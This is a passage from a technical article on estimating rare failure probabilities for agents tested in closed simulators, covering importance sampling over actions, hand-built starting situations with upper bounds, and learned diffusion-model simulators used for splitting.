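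If the agent chooses its actions at random with known probabilities, the tester can make a better correction by applying importance sampling to the actions. The weight of each step is the probability that the tested agent would take the action, divided by the probability that the steering policy would. The weight of the run is the product of these step weights. The simulator's own randomness cancels, so this works even with a closed simulator. If each of 20 actions had probability 0.5 for the agent and 0.9 for the steering policy, the weight of the run would be (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻⁶.

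The agent must observe the whole approach so that its memory matches the situation in which it takes over. The steering policy must also give some probability to every action the agent might take on a path to failure, or the estimate will leave out some failures. If the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation, the weight is zero as soon as the steering policy chooses differently, and the correction is useless.

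### Starting from hand-built situations

Some simulators can't restore a state but let the tester choose where an episode begins. For example, a tester can place a pedestrian two metres in front of a moving robot and count how often they collide. *PRISMA* estimates the probability of a crash given an initial situation like this one. If the simulation is fully deterministic, one run per situation is enough, and otherwise the tester has to repeat the run, as *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) explains.

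To get the failure probability, the tester must multiply this number by the chance that an ordinary episode reaches such a situation. The hand-built situations must also have the same mix of speeds, positions and hidden variables as those reached in ordinary episodes, or the estimate will be wrong, as in the hidden-fault example.

An upper bound requires weaker assumptions than an estimate. Suppose that every failure must pass through a certain level, and that the hand-built situations are on average at least as dangerous as the states in which ordinary runs reach that level. If none of 3,700 ordinary episodes reaches the level, and none of 3,700 hand-built starts ends in failure, each of the two probabilities is below 0.001 with 97.5% confidence. Their product is then below 10⁻⁶ with at least 95% confidence, after 7,400 runs instead of three million ordinary episodes. But the saving depends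 entirely on the assumption about how dangerous the hand-built situations are, which the 7,400 runs don't test.

### Learning a simulator that can restart

A tester can also train a model to imitate the closed simulator, and then apply splitting to the model. López and Azarbahram tried this with a simulated wireless network, where the failure is a delay that stays above a threshold for five seconds. Their learned simulator is a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data. It takes the last 64 delay measurements (3.2 seconds) and generates the next 16. New noise gives a different continuation, so clones diverge.

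A snapshot of this model contains only the 64 measurements and a counter for how long the delay has been too high. The counter is necessary because the five-second limit is longer than the recorded history. The snapshot doesn't include the network's hidden health, which the original simulator tracks, so the model has to infer it from the recent delays. If the learned simulator were a recurrent neural network, the snapshot would also need the neural network's hidden layer, as *Efficiently Answering Durability Prediction Queries* points out.

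López and Azarbahram trained the model on 20,000 runs of the original simulator and gave more weight to data from runs close to failure. The learned simulator's estimates of failure probability closely followed the original's at different traffic loads. With the same amount of simulation, splitting could estimate rarer failures in the learned simulator than plain Monte Carlo could.

This is encouraging, but the original simulator could also be restarted, which made it possible to check the rare probabilities. With a closed simulator, a tester can compare the model with the simulator only on events that plain Monte Carlo can measure. In 20,000 ordinary runs, an event with probability 0.01 occurs about 200 times, which gives a relative error of 7%. A failure with probability 10⁻⁶ has a 2% chance of occurring at all in those runs, so the model would almost certainly have to predict the last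 steps before the failure without any examples of them in its training data.

Small errors also compound from level to level, as they do with faulty restores. If the learned simulator makes each of six conditional probabilities 10% too high, the final estimate is 77% too high.

The tester can run the real agent inside the learned simulator and save the agent's memory with each snapshot. The simulator then has to learn only the environment, but it must correctly predict the effects of actions that were rare in its training data. For example, a car's emergency braking may rarely appear in ordinary runs yet determine whether a near miss becomes a collision.

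If the original simulator accepts inputs, the tester doesn't have to rely on the learned simulator for the probability. The tester can use the learned simulator to look for dangerous disturbances, then run them in the original and apply importance weights. A poor model would make this estimate less precise but not biased, as long as every disturbance that can cause a failure has some chance of being drawn. A closed simulator doesn't allow this, so only plain Monte Carlo gives an estimate that doesn't depend on the learned model.
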